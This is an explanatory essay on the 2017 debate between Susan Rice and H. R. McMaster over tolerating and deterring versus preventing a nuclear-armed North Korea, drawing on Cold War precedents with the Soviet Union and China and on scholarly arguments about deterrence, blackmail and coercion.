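# Should a nuclear North Korea have been tolerated and deterred, or prevented?

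## What did Rice and McMaster disagree about in 2017?

North Korea has about 26 million people and occupies the northern half of the Korean peninsula. It borders China and Russia to the north and South Korea, an American ally, to the south. The Kim family has ruled it since its founding in 1948, and the current leader, Kim Jong Un, succeeded his father, Kim Jong Il, in 2011. North Korea and the United States fought each other from 1950 to 1953 in a war that ended with an armistice, not a peace treaty. The United States still keeps nearly 29,000 troops in the South under a mutual defense treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Many of South Korea's 630,000 soldiers and North Korea's 1.2 million face each other near the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land that divides the two countries.

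By the summer of 2017, North Korea was close to being able to hit American cities with nuclear weapons. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, argued that the United States could, if it had to, tolerate those weapons without approving of them and deter their use by threatening retaliation. H. R. McMaster, Donald Trump's national security adviser at the time, answered that deterrence theory might not apply to a regime like Kim Jong Un's.

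### The crisis

In December 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It had not completed the safeguards agreement that lets inspectors check that promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022*. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Five more tests followed, in May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. All six took place underground at the Punggye-ri site, and their estimated yields grew over the series, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports.

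Kim Jong Un sped up the program. According to *North Korea’s Shift to Diplomacy in 2018* (2019), he carried out four of the six nuclear tests and fired 80 ballistic missiles between 2011 and 2017, roughly twice as many missiles as his father fired in 17 years, with about half of the launches in 2016 and 2017. The sixth test, on September 3, 2017, was by far the largest. Brookings (2018) cites estimates as high as 250 kilotons, more than fifteen times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from either a thermonuclear device or a boosted fission bomb.

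North Korea's missiles turned a long-running problem into a crisis, because a bomb in a tunnel could not threaten an American city. On July 4, 2017, North Korea launched its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Hwasong-14. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it traveled only about 930 kilometers across the ground but climbed to around 2,800 kilometers and flew for about 40 minutes. North Korea had fired it almost straight up, so it came down in the Sea of Japan, but analysts can calculate from the height how far the same missile would go on a flatter path. North Korea launched a second ICBM later that month. Hanham and Ji (2017), in *Advances in North Korea’s Missile Program and What Comes Next*, judged both capable of reaching the US mainland. They noted that such a range, together with progress on warheads, had long been considered a line that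 might bring an American military response if crossed.

Rice's article and McMaster's reply both appeared in the second week of August. On August 8, The Washington Post reported a US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that North Korea had made nuclear warheads small enough for its missiles, including those that could reach much of the US mainland (Arms Control Association, *U.S., North Korea Jockey Over Missile Tests*). The same day, Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury." Lardner (2017) reported in the Associated Press article *U.S. officials say confrontation with North Korea not imminent* that North Korea responded by threatening to drop four missiles into the sea near Guam, a US island territory some 2,000 miles from Pyongyang, and that Trump declared the US military "locked and loaded" on August 11.

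The tests went on through the autumn. On November 29 North Korea launched a larger ICBM, the Hwasong-15, which rose more than 4,000 kilometers, and Kim announced that he had completed "the state nuclear force." But Pacific Forum (2018) reported that the missile appeared to break into three pieces on the way down, which suggested that North Korea had not yet mastered re-entry, when a warhead has to survive the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. So throughout the argument between Rice and McMaster, nobody outside North Korea knew whether Kim could deliver a bomb to an American city, though both of them argued as if he soon could.

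### The vocabulary

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected loss from acting exceed the gain. The United States deters North Korea if Kim believes he would lose his country and his life by firing a nuclear missile at Los Angeles. His expected loss depends on how bad the punishment would be and how likely he thinks the Americans are to carry it out.

Extended deterrence is a promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally. For example, the United States threatens to destroy North Korea if it drops a nuclear bomb on Seoul or Tokyo. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. North Korea would have one if enough of its missiles, on trucks and in tunnels, could survive an American bombing campaign for it to retaliate. Coercion differs from deterrence in that it aims to make an opponent concede something,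 through threats or limited force. An American president would be using coercion by threatening to bomb North Korea unless Kim gives up his missiles.

The most important distinction here is between pre-emptive and preventive first strikes. A country attacks pre-emptively when it believes its enemy is about to attack. For example, the United States might bomb North Korean nuclear missiles because satellites show crews readying them and Washington concludes that they will launch within hours. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining or enlarging a capability that might be dangerous later. Bombing North Korea's missile factories when no attack seemed imminent, because they might produce a reliable ICBM in two years, would be preventive.

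People constantly confused preemptive war with preventive war in 2017. A Hoover Institution commentary pointed out that "preemptive" was the wrong word for the strike then under discussion. Rice made the same mistake on CNN, where, Time reported, she called a "pre-emptive war" with North Korea "foolish and catastrophic." She meant an attack on the weapons program when no North Korean launch was imminent, which would be preventive. McMaster used the right term. In an interview that aired on August 5, he restated his interviewer's question as one about "plans for a preventive war," according to The Korea Times' *US preparing for 'preventive war' with N. Korea* (2017). He then said that the administration had to provide the president with options.

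### Rice's article

In a New York Times article on August 10, Rice wrote, "History shows that we can, if we must, tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea" (quoted the same day in The Hill's *Susan Rice*). She pointed to the far larger Soviet arsenal that the United States had tolerated during the Cold War.

The words "if we must" matter because Rice was recommending what was left after other policies had failed. In an interview that day, she conceded that four successive administrations, including the one she had served in, had tried sanctions, pressure and cooperation with China, and that North Korea had pressed ahead anyway, as the Washington Examiner's *Susan Rice concedes Obama-era strategy to curtail North Korea’s nuclear program* reported.

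Her toleration also came with many conditions. The United States should not "legitimize" North Korea by formally recognizing it as a nuclear state. It should make plain that any use of nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies would "result in annihilation of North Korea." She drew the same red line at proof that North Korea had given or sold nuclear weapons to another state or to a non-state group. The Washington Examiner's *Susan Rice* (2017) also lists stronger missile defenses, still tighter sanctions, and talks with China about how to negotiate the arsenal down. She also wanted Trump to stop talking about fire and fury, because she worried that if Kim believed the threats he might act rashly, and the peninsula could slide into a war that neither government had chosen.

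Rice accepted that war may sometimes be necessary, and the deterrence she described rested on a threat of swift and massive military action if North Korea moved to attack the United States or its allies, according to a CNN report carried by GantNews. Her claim was the narrower one that "war is not necessary to achieve prevention." By prevention she seems to have meant preventing a nuclear attack, since in the next sentence she accepts that the weapons may stay. McMaster wanted to prevent the capability itself, so a good part of their disagreement was over what had to be prevented.

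### McMaster's reply

McMaster had set out the administration's position before Rice wrote. In the interview that aired on August 5, he said that North Korean nuclear weapons able to threaten the United States would be "intolerable from the President's perspective" and that the options had to include a military one, according to another CNN piece carried by GantNews. Lucey (2017), in *Trump national security adviser stresses North Korea threat*, reported that McMaster granted that a war would be very costly and preferred to get results by pressure.

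On August 13 George Stephanopoulos of ABC asked him directly whether Rice was right. "No, she's not right," McMaster said, and went on, in the transcript that Grabien's *McMaster* gives, to ask how the classical theory of deterrence could hold for "a regime like the regime in North Korea." His reasons took the form of further questions. This was a regime that brutalized its own people, threatened its neighbors continuously, might now threaten the United States directly, and murdered its opponents, even within the ruling family. The last point referred to Kim's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, who had died of nerve-agent poisoning at Kuala Lumpur airport that February. (McMaster said sarin; Malaysian police had identified VX.)

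Critics pointed out a flaw in McMaster's argument within a day. The American Conservative's *North Korea and McMaster’s Deterrence Dishonesty* objected that nothing on his list bears on whether North Korea's leaders want to survive, and deterrence requires only that they do. A ruler who kills rivals in airports may still want very much to stay alive. Lardner reported that on the same Sunday as McMaster's interview, the CIA director, Mike Pompeo, described Kim as "rational" and responsive to "adverse circumstances." McMaster explained his stronger reason, a fear that Kim would use the weapons for blackmail, more fully in a December interview that the Washington Institute quoted.

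McMaster hardened the position on October 19 at an event of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Some people, he said, proposed to accept and deter. "Well, accept and deter is unacceptable," he said in remarks printed by Quartz, and this put the United States "in a race to resolve this, short of military action." Davenport (2017) reported in *Trump Boxes U.S. In on North Korea* that Pompeo told the same audience that time was running out and that Trump would use force if necessary to stop North Korea from holding America at risk. About 60 members of Congress from both parties took the possibility seriously enough to back a bill requiring the president to get authorization before any strike.

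The talk of a race follows from the logic of preventive attack. An attack gets harder as the target builds more missiles and spreads them out, and once North Korea has a second-strike capability against the United States, attacking it risks an American city. Anyone who wants to attack, or to get concessions by threatening to, has to do so before then, whereas Rice's policy had no such deadline.

McMaster's refusal was in one sense old policy. Bill Clinton said in 1993 that the United States could not let North Korea develop a bomb, and George W. Bush said in 2003 that it would not tolerate nuclear weapons there. In October 2017, eleven years after North Korea's first nuclear test, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was still saying that the United States would not accept a nuclear-armed North Korea (Garamone 2017, *Mattis*).

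### Where they actually differed

Rice and McMaster agreed on more than the television exchange suggests. Both wanted North Korea to give up its weapons, favored tighter sanctions, and refused to recognize it as a nuclear state. They would also have answered a North Korean attack with overwhelming force. On the day he rejected Rice's view, McMaster also stressed a "very determined diplomatic effort."

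Sanctions, then, are compatible with both positions. A government can use them to slow the arsenal's growth while deterring North Korea, or as the last step before bombing to prevent a nuclear North Korea. Talks are also compatible with both, although McMaster was impatient with them. He complained in October of "long, drawn-out negotiations" that ended in agreements North Korea then broke, while Secretary of State Rex Tillerson was offering to talk without preconditions and Trump was tweeting that Tillerson was wasting his time. On October 20, Choe Son-hui, a senior North Korean diplomat, said that her country was not planning to hold talks on nuclear weapons and that Washington would have to "get along" with its nuclear status.

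Russia and China supported a "freeze-for-freeze," in which North Korea would halt its nuclear and missile tests and the United States and South Korea would scale back their joint military exercises. McMaster dismissed the idea, arguing that such a deal "locks in the status quo as the new normal." But someone with his aims could easily have favored it. Kim still needed flight tests to finish the capability McMaster called intolerable, and a halt in August 2017 would have come before the Hwasong-15's first flight. Someone with Rice's aims could also have favored the freeze, as a cap on an arsenal that North Korea was going to keep.

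Rice and McMaster's remaining disagreement was over whether possession of nuclear missiles could by itself justify a war. It concerned one situation, in which North Korea has missiles that can reach the United States, is not about to fire them, has transferred nothing to anyone, and has refused to give them up despite sanctions and talks. Rice would continue to deter North Korea. McMaster ruled that out, and he had already ruled out a freeze and slow negotiation, which left him little besides a preventive attack.

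McMaster never quite said that it did. In August and October he spoke of options and of a race to resolve the crisis short of military action. The Week's *McMaster says potential for war with North Korea is 'increasing every day'* reports that he went further in December, arguing that preventive war might be the only way to stop the regime. He also dismissed the comparison with the Soviet Union. It is hard to know how literally to take him. Joel Wit, who had negotiated with North Korea under Clinton, told Quartz that McMaster might be laying the groundwork for military action, trying to frighten China into imposing heavy sanctions, or both. If McMaster's aim was coercion, he could not have conceded Rice's point in public even if he agreed with it in private, because a threat to attack loses its force if the person making it admits he could live with a nuclear North Korea.

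If we take them at their word, though, Rice and McMaster expected different things from a North Korea that kept its weapons. Rice expected the threat of annihilation to keep Kim from firing a nuclear weapon or handing one over, and she thought war was most likely to start if he misread American threats. McMaster thought the threat that had deterred Moscow might not deter Pyongyang, and that each further missile test would leave the United States with fewer options for dealing with North Korea.

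## Why might deterrence work on North Korea?

Rice's confidence that a threat of annihilation would restrain Kim depends on four claims:

1. Kim wants his regime to survive.
2. Using a nuclear weapon would end it.
3. He knows that it would.
4. He controls the weapons, so nobody else will fire them.

None of these requires Kim to be decent or peaceful, but some have much better evidence behind them than others.

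The main evidence that Kim wants to survive is the reason his government gives for having nuclear weapons. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (2017), in *The Korean Missile Crisis*, noted that Kim's spokespeople had stressed that he would not suffer the fate of Saddam Hussein of Iraq or Muammar al-Qaddafi of Libya. The United States attacked both men after they gave up their nuclear programs. Wolfsthal (2017), in *How to Reason With a Nuclear Rogue*, also thought that Kim wanted the weapons to preserve his regime, though he added "as far as we can divine." Kim may also want to conquer the South, but that would make deterrence fail only if he thought he could try it and survive.

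There is little doubt that the United States could destroy Kim Jong Un. Roehrig and Logan (2024), in *Deterring a Nuclear North Korea*, judged that nuclear use "would almost certainly lead to the end of the Kim regime." Whether an American president would retaliate depends on which city Kim attacked. The president would surely retaliate for an attack on Los Angeles. If Kim struck Seoul, retaliation would put American cities at risk, and Wolfsthal expected allies to ask whether the United States would trade Seattle for Seoul. The American threat is therefore less certain when it is meant to protect allies, which is known as extended deterrence.

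Roehrig and Logan think Kim is "likely well aware" of how a nuclear war would end for him, but they are inferring this about a man few outsiders have met. Sagan was less sure. Kim tolerates no dissent and has reportedly executed relatives and rivals, so his generals may be too frightened to tell him a war would be a disaster. He might imagine Americans would ask for peace once he had destroyed their air bases and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

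Outsiders know least about who can fire North Korea's nuclear weapons. Kim is so wary of rivals that he has good reason to keep the decision to himself in peacetime. But Sagan worried about wartime, because Kim may have told his generals to launch everything if an American strike kills him, as Saddam did before the 1990–91 Gulf War.

The weakest of the four claims is probably that Kim knows what would follow, because it rests on the judgment of one man whom nobody dares to correct. The list also omits the condition that a threat of destruction restrains Kim only if he believes that holding his fire will keep him alive. If he becomes convinced that the Americans will attack anyway, he has little to lose by firing.

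### Two programs the United States left alone

American officials had twice before considered a preventive attack on a hostile communist state's nuclear program, and both times decided against it.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. Sagan recounts that the Truman administration contemplated a preventive attack in 1950. It concluded that the war would be similar in scope to the Second World War, and that containing Soviet expansion and deterring a Soviet attack would be better. The Soviets were still years away from testing an intercontinental missile, so such a war would have put American cities at less risk than a war with North Korea would once Kim's missiles worked.

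The Chinese case is closer to the Korean one. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructed it from declassified files. One adviser recalled that John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president feared a nuclear China would be "intolerable." In 2017 McMaster used the same word about North Korean missiles.

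Much of the alarm was about Mao Zedong's sanity. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and recommended "nuclear sterilization" of China by a "few rather small bangs." Mao had encouraged such fears. Wolfsthal quotes him as saying that he was not afraid of nuclear war, since China had 600 million people and would still have 300 million if half of them died. Wolfsthal began his article by describing an Asian state that threatened America with annihilation and was acquiring a bomb that outsiders could not destroy without a terrible war, then told readers that the state was China in 1964.

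Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China sign a ban on nuclear tests. The options included propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But the Chiefs doubted that China would keep to a treaty it was forced to sign, and they warned that it might retaliate. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

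In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that a nuclear China would become "more restrained," because those without the weapons shouted loudest. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without losing the planes, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961.

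While these discussions went on, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, studied what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. Because American weapons could reach China but not the reverse, he thought China was "exceedingly unlikely" to use a nuclear weapon first unless someone seriously attacked its mainland. He expected its leaders to remain as cautious in military policy as before.

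The following April he examined the attack itself. Bombing would take a great many sorties, and American intelligence might not have found all the targets. Success would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He preferred to keep covert action in reserve in case China openly attacked a neighbor.

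On September 15, 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test seemed close, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let it happen than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." The president agreed. They left open an attack during a war with China, or a joint one with the Soviets. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first device on October 16.

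China's first nuclear test showed how poor American intelligence had been. The CIA had expected a plutonium bomb and believed the reactor was at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium, which the plant at Lanzhou could make, but the CIA had thought that plant was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone would not have stopped the test.

China's case matters to Rice's argument mainly because American leaders had taken Mao's talk as a guide to what he would do with a bomb, and they were wrong. Burr and Richelson conclude that getting the bomb "did not produce an onslaught against his neighbors." The worst fears of 1963 did not come true, although China did fight the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons, and Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities. McMaster reasoned about Kim much as Alsop had about Mao.

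The precedent is limited because Robert Johnson's reassurance relied on China's inability to strike the United States, and Kim was about to acquire that ability. Johnson apparently thought his argument would still hold once China could do so. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the judgment that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry." George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected at the time that losing two or three of its top cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China. If he was right, Mao would not necessarily have been willing to start the exchange, but an American president would have good reason to hesitate before retaliating.

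President Johnson also had motives unrelated to any faith in deterrence. The election was weeks away, he was running as the peace candidate, and the Soviets had refused to help. Toleration also had a downside, since intelligence reports after the test suggested that the leaders of Japan and India were considering bombs of their own, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### Fifty years without a second Korean War

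The other main evidence for Rice's side is North Korea's history, mostly from before it had nuclear weapons. In *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War* (2003), the political scientist David Kang pointed out that scholars and officials had repeatedly predicted another North Korean invasion since the Korean War. They expected one after the 1961 military coup in Seoul, during Richard Nixon's withdrawal of some American troops, after the assassination of South Korea's president in 1979, after another coup in 1980, during the mass protests of 1986–87, and during the nuclear crisis of 1992–94. None came, and Kang's explanation was that "deterrence works."

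Many of the predictions drew on theories of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it sees its advantage slipping away. Kang replied that North Korea never had an advantage to lose. The South always had about twice as many people. Its economy was already larger in 1960, at $1.95 billion against $1.52 billion, and by 1970 it was twice the size of the North's. Invading the South would also have meant fighting the United States, which had troops stationed there. By the time Kang wrote, the North's economy was about a twentieth the size of the South's, and he saw no reason for the North to attack then if it had not done so when its economy was three-quarters the size.

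Other scholars feared that a collapsing regime might start a war it would probably lose, because peace meant certain ruin. Kang answered that the alternatives to war did not look so hopeless to Pyongyang, since Libya and Cuba had survived years of American pressure. Libya is now a poor example, because Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear program later that year, and rebels with American and allied air support overthrew and killed him in 2011.

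The record Kang cites is long, but it is uncertain whether deterrence explains it, because it is hard to prove why something did not occur. The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2017* recalls that the Israeli foreign minister Abba Eban called deterrence "the science of things that do not occur." Perhaps North Korea did not invade because it could not count on Chinese or Soviet help. Even so, people who thought the Kims were reckless enough to invade predicted it for half a century and were wrong each time. The record is less informative about smaller attacks, which North Korea kept making throughout.

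Idomoto and Kang (2025) later restated the case for stability in *The Bargaining Theory of War and North Korea*. In bargaining theory, rivals are more likely to fight when they misjudge each other's strength, or when the balance of power is changing so fast that neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. They argue that neither condition holds on the peninsula today. In 2017, though, the balance between North Korea and the United States was changing fast, because North Korea was gaining the ability to hit American cities. According to the theory, this gave the United States a motive for preventive attack.

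### Sagan and the unwanted war

Sagan's article makes the fullest case from that period for Rice's conclusion, even though he has long criticized nuclear weapons. CISAC's *Why nuclear deterrence can work on North Korea* quotes him telling a Stanford audience, "I accept deterrence reluctantly." He argued that Washington should admit it had failed to keep the bomb and the missiles out of Kim's hands. North Korea "no longer poses a nonproliferation problem; it poses a nuclear deterrence problem," he wrote, and the time for a successful attack had passed. The ICBM launch in late July had taken the United States completely by surprise, so North Korea could evidently take such a missile out of storage and fire it before anyone could react.

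Sagan thought the gravest danger was a war that none of the governments wanted. During the Cold War, the strategist Thomas Schelling described "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack," in which each side might strike simply because it thinks the other is about to. Sagan saw three governments in that position in Korea. In 2013 the head of South Korea's armed forces said that his country would strike first if the North was clearly about to use a nuclear weapon, and that it need not consult the Americans. In 2016 North Korea announced that it too had adopted a policy of pre-emptive attack.

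With plans like these in place, a mistake could start a war. If North Korea moved missiles out of their caves for a drill, Seoul might read the movement as preparation for a launch and attack pre-emptively. Or Kim might mistake an allied exercise that rehearses killing him for a real attack. On September 27, 2017, several American service members and their families received fake evacuation orders by text message and social media. The military quickly denounced the messages, but Sagan thought an episode like this could persuade North Korea that an invasion was coming.

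He also used the political scientist Barry Posen's argument against a limited strike on missile sites. Advocates of such a strike assumed that Kim would not retaliate because he feared a larger American attack. But if that fear would restrain him even after his country had been bombed, it should also restrain him without a strike. Anyone who thinks Kim cannot be deterred has to expect him to retaliate for even a small strike.

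### What changes when the arsenal is small

According to Sagan, American intelligence agencies estimated in 2017 that Kim had up to 60 warheads. The Soviet Union had thousands. Kim's smaller arsenal could do less damage, but it is also easier to destroy. An American attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the warheads would leave 1,000 from a force of 10,000 but only six from a force of 60, and missile defenses might stop some of those six.

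Pollack (2017), in *From LeMay to McMaster*, explains why this vulnerability endangers both sides. Early theorists of deterrence concentrated on protecting their own side's second-strike capability, but Schelling and others saw that the opponent's mattered just as much. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack is under pressure to fire them first. Its enemy knows this and is under pressure to strike even earlier.

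Suppose that in a crisis Kim puts the probability of an imminent American attack at *p*, and believes that such an attack would finish him if he waits. He thinks his chance of surviving is 1 − *p* if he waits and *s* if he fires first, so he should wait as long as 1 − *p* is greater than *s*. To use invented numbers, if *s* is 5 percent, he waits until he is 95 percent sure that the attack is coming. But if he has persuaded himself that the Americans would make peace after losing their bases, and puts *s* at 40 percent, he fires once he is 60 percent sure. Each American threat raises *p*, so threats can push a ruler toward nuclear use even when survival is all he wants.

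Kim could make waiting safer by ordering his generals in advance to retaliate if he dies, but then he would no longer be the only person who can start a nuclear war. He could also build more missiles and hide them better, which would reduce the pressure to fire early. That is a problem for Rice's side, because her policy was supposed to prevent this larger arsenal.

The Soviet comparison is also less reassuring because deterrence nearly failed during the Cold War. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion on the assumption that no nuclear weapons had reached the island. Sagan writes that well over 60 were already there and that an attack would almost certainly have led to nuclear strikes on the United States. During the crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviets could easily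 have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Fidel Castro, expecting an invasion, urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States. Khrushchev thought this was insane, and he could refuse because he controlled the weapons. A North Korean leader who felt as threatened as Castro did would control his own nuclear weapons.

### What Rice's policy has to add

Roehrig and Logan divide deterrence into a clear demand, a credible threat, and a credible assurance that the opponent will not be punished if it complies. Rice's article was strongest on the threat, but Kim also had to believe that he would be safe if he complied.

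An American assurance that Kim was safe from attack would have been hard to believe in 2017. Sagan observed that Trump, in his "fire and fury" warning, promised to respond to further North Korean threats, whereas American policy had been to respond to acts of aggression. After Trump told the United Nations that Kim was on a suicide mission, Kim replied that the speech had convinced him his path was correct. McMaster's refusal to "accept and deter" made such an assurance even harder to believe. Vipin Narang, a political scientist on the Stanford panel, said that Americans dislike being deterred from striking first, but that a policy of deterrence would require them to accept it. An administration could not easily threaten a preventive attack to win concessions while also persuading Kim that he was safe.

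Sagan therefore wanted American leaders to rule out preventive nuclear war and to say consistently that they would not overthrow Kim unless he started a war. He proposed restoring the hotline between North and South. He also proposed changing allied military exercises in return for North Korea limiting its missile tests and announcing them in advance. Wolfsthal called for immediate talks so that Washington could tell Kim's government directly which actions would bring a military response. Neither man treated such contact as a reward, and without it Kim would have to work out American intentions from tweets and troop movements.

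Some of these measures conflict with protecting allies. A large military exercise may reassure Seoul but alarm Pyongyang, and canceling it may do the opposite. Similarly, the stronger missile defenses Rice called for might save a city, but they also make Kim less confident that the few missiles he had left after an attack would get through. Sagan supported them anyway because they complicate North Korea's military planning. But he warned that several missiles fired at once could overwhelm them, and that American planners should expect some nuclear-armed missiles to get through. To reassure South Korea, he preferred to keep nuclear-capable bombers on alert in Guam and send submarines on occasional visits rather than base tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea, where the North could destroy them in a first strike.

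Assurance can also be risky, because Kim may feel freer to shell an island or sink a ship if he is confident that Washington will not attack him. Roehrig and Logan think a large war is most likely to start when a crisis escalates.

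## Why might deterrence fail?

McMaster gave several reasons for thinking deterrence would fail, which Defense One's *The World According to H.R. McMaster* collects. Besides the brutality he had cited on ABC, he feared that Kim would use his missiles for blackmail, threatening to incinerate Los Angeles unless America abandoned South Korea, which would leave the South open to invasion. He also feared that North Korea might sell nuclear weapons to America's enemies, since it had already exported missiles and nuclear-related materials to countries such as Iran and Syria. People who plan for the end of the Kim regime also worry that nobody will control the weapons during a coup or a collapse.

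Each argument makes a different prediction about a North Korea that keeps its weapons:

| Argument | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The regime is too brutal to deter | Kim uses a nuclear weapon even though America will destroy him for it |
| Nuclear blackmail | Kim demands a large concession, such as the end of the American alliance with South Korea, and gets it |
| Aggression under nuclear protection | North Korea attacks the South more often or more heavily than it did without the bomb, and the allies hold back from replying |
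| Transfer | North Korean weapons, material or know-how reach another state or group |
| Loss of control | During a coup or collapse, somebody other than Kim fires, sells or loses a weapon |

Of the five arguments that deterrence might fail, only the argument from brutality depends on Kim being irrational. A ruler who wants above all to survive might still try blackmail, shell an island or sell plutonium if he thought he would get away with it, and even a sane ruler could lose control of his army. McMaster's critics in August 2017 mostly argued that Kim was rational, but even if they were right, that left the other four arguments unanswered.

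### Brutality and desperation

Critics replied that brutal regimes can be deterred. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, wrote that the United States had done so with nuclear weapons for decades. Tom Nichols, a professor who writes on strategy, pointed out that America had used deterrence against Stalin and Mao. Both men killed far more of their own people than Kim has, and neither used a nuclear weapon.

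The Washington Examiner's *H.R. McMaster is right, the US can't live with North Korean nuclear-ICBMs* (2017) quotes both replies and concedes the history. It then defends McMaster's point by suggesting that Kim Jong Un is so brutal that he may be irrational and "might simply not care" about American retaliation. Its evidence is that he sinks South Korean ships and executes opponents in grotesque ways. But the best-known sinking, of the corvette Cheonan, was in March 2010, when Kim Jong Il still ruled. North Korea has always denied sinking the ship, as a government that feared retaliation would.

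Kim might misread a political development, or believe he could get away with an attack. A sane ruler can make either mistake, so the article's scenarios are more plausible than its diagnosis of him. The historian Margaret MacMillan, whose essay on the First World War McMaster often recommended, told Defense One that with North Korea "we're dealing in the dark." The powers of 1914 at least had ambassadors in each other's capitals, and they still went to war, partly because the Germans and Austrians kept telling themselves that Russia was bluffing.

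Victor Cha, who worked on Korea in George W. Bush's White House, had a better argument for worrying about Kim, because it assumes a leader who calculates. In a 2002 article and a book-length debate with David Kang the next year, Cha argued that the leader of a weak state compares war with the future he expects if he does nothing. If that future is bad enough, attacking a stronger state can be his best choice, even though he will probably lose.

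Deterrence might fail if a ruler who expects to lose power thinks violence could get him a better deal than he has now, even if he doesn't believe he can win a war. Suppose he thinks that sanctions and hunger leave him a 20 percent chance of still being in power in five years. He also thinks that shelling Seoul for a day and then offering talks has a 30 percent chance of frightening his enemies into a bargain that saves him, and a 70 percent chance of starting a war that kills him. On these invented numbers, he should attack because it gives him a better chance of keeping power.

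Cha also drew on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose under risk. They found that people who see themselves as facing a loss accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. The usual example is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japan's leaders doubted they could win, but an American oil embargo made waiting look worse.

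If Cha is right, North Korea should be most dangerous when its position is getting worse fast. Its position worsened sharply in the 1990s, when it lost its Soviet subsidies and a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people, yet it did not invade the South. This is evidence against the idea that desperation would lead it to start an all-out war, but weaker evidence against the limited violence that Cha thought more likely.

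His argument also does not support McMaster's position. If desperation makes Kim dangerous, tighter sanctions and threats of attack can make him more dangerous. Cha recommended giving North Korea something to lose, while preparing to punish it if that failed. In January 2018, after the White House had dropped him as its choice for ambassador to Seoul, he argued in The Washington Post against a limited strike. He made the same objection as Posen, that if Kim could not be deterred, he would retaliate.

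### Nuclear blackmail

McMaster's blackmail scenario works only if Kim threatens Los Angeles, the president believes Kim might carry out the threat, and the president would rather abandon South Korea than run the risk. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because if Kim destroyed Los Angeles over American troops staying in Korea, he would die without gaining the South.

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. These episodes include 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. The chapter counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

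Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for challengers without nuclear weapons. Challengers that were the only side with the bomb succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for all other challengers. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for factors such as the conventional balance and the stakes, the gap between nuclear and other challengers was no longer statistically significant. So the data do not show that the bomb makes threats weaker, but they give no sign that it makes them stronger. One of the failures was the American demand in 1968 that North Korea release the USS Pueblo, a captured spy ship, when the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and North Korea had none.

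Sechser and Fuhrmann explain why nuclear threats have failed partly by the limits of the weapons. A bomb cannot seize a city intact or free a hostage. Using one to win a concession would also do enormous harm to the state that used it, and a state making demands rarely has its survival at stake, whereas a state defending itself may. In 2013 Kim threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions and the allies curtailed their exercises. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich 2017), a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, lists this threat among the failures, though Kim had not yet tested a missile that could reach an American city when he made it.

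In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig, the best-known scholar on the other side, studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He explains this with the theory of brinkmanship, in which each side lets the risk of nuclear war rise until one of them gives way. In a simple version, a state gains *V* if it wins and loses *C* if there is a nuclear war. It holds out as long as (1 − *r*)*V* > *rC*, where *r* is the risk of war, or equivalently as long as *r* < *V*/(*V* + *C*). A larger arsenal lowers *C* because its owner can limit the damage it would suffer. The better-armed side can therefore run a greater risk, and its opponent gives way first.

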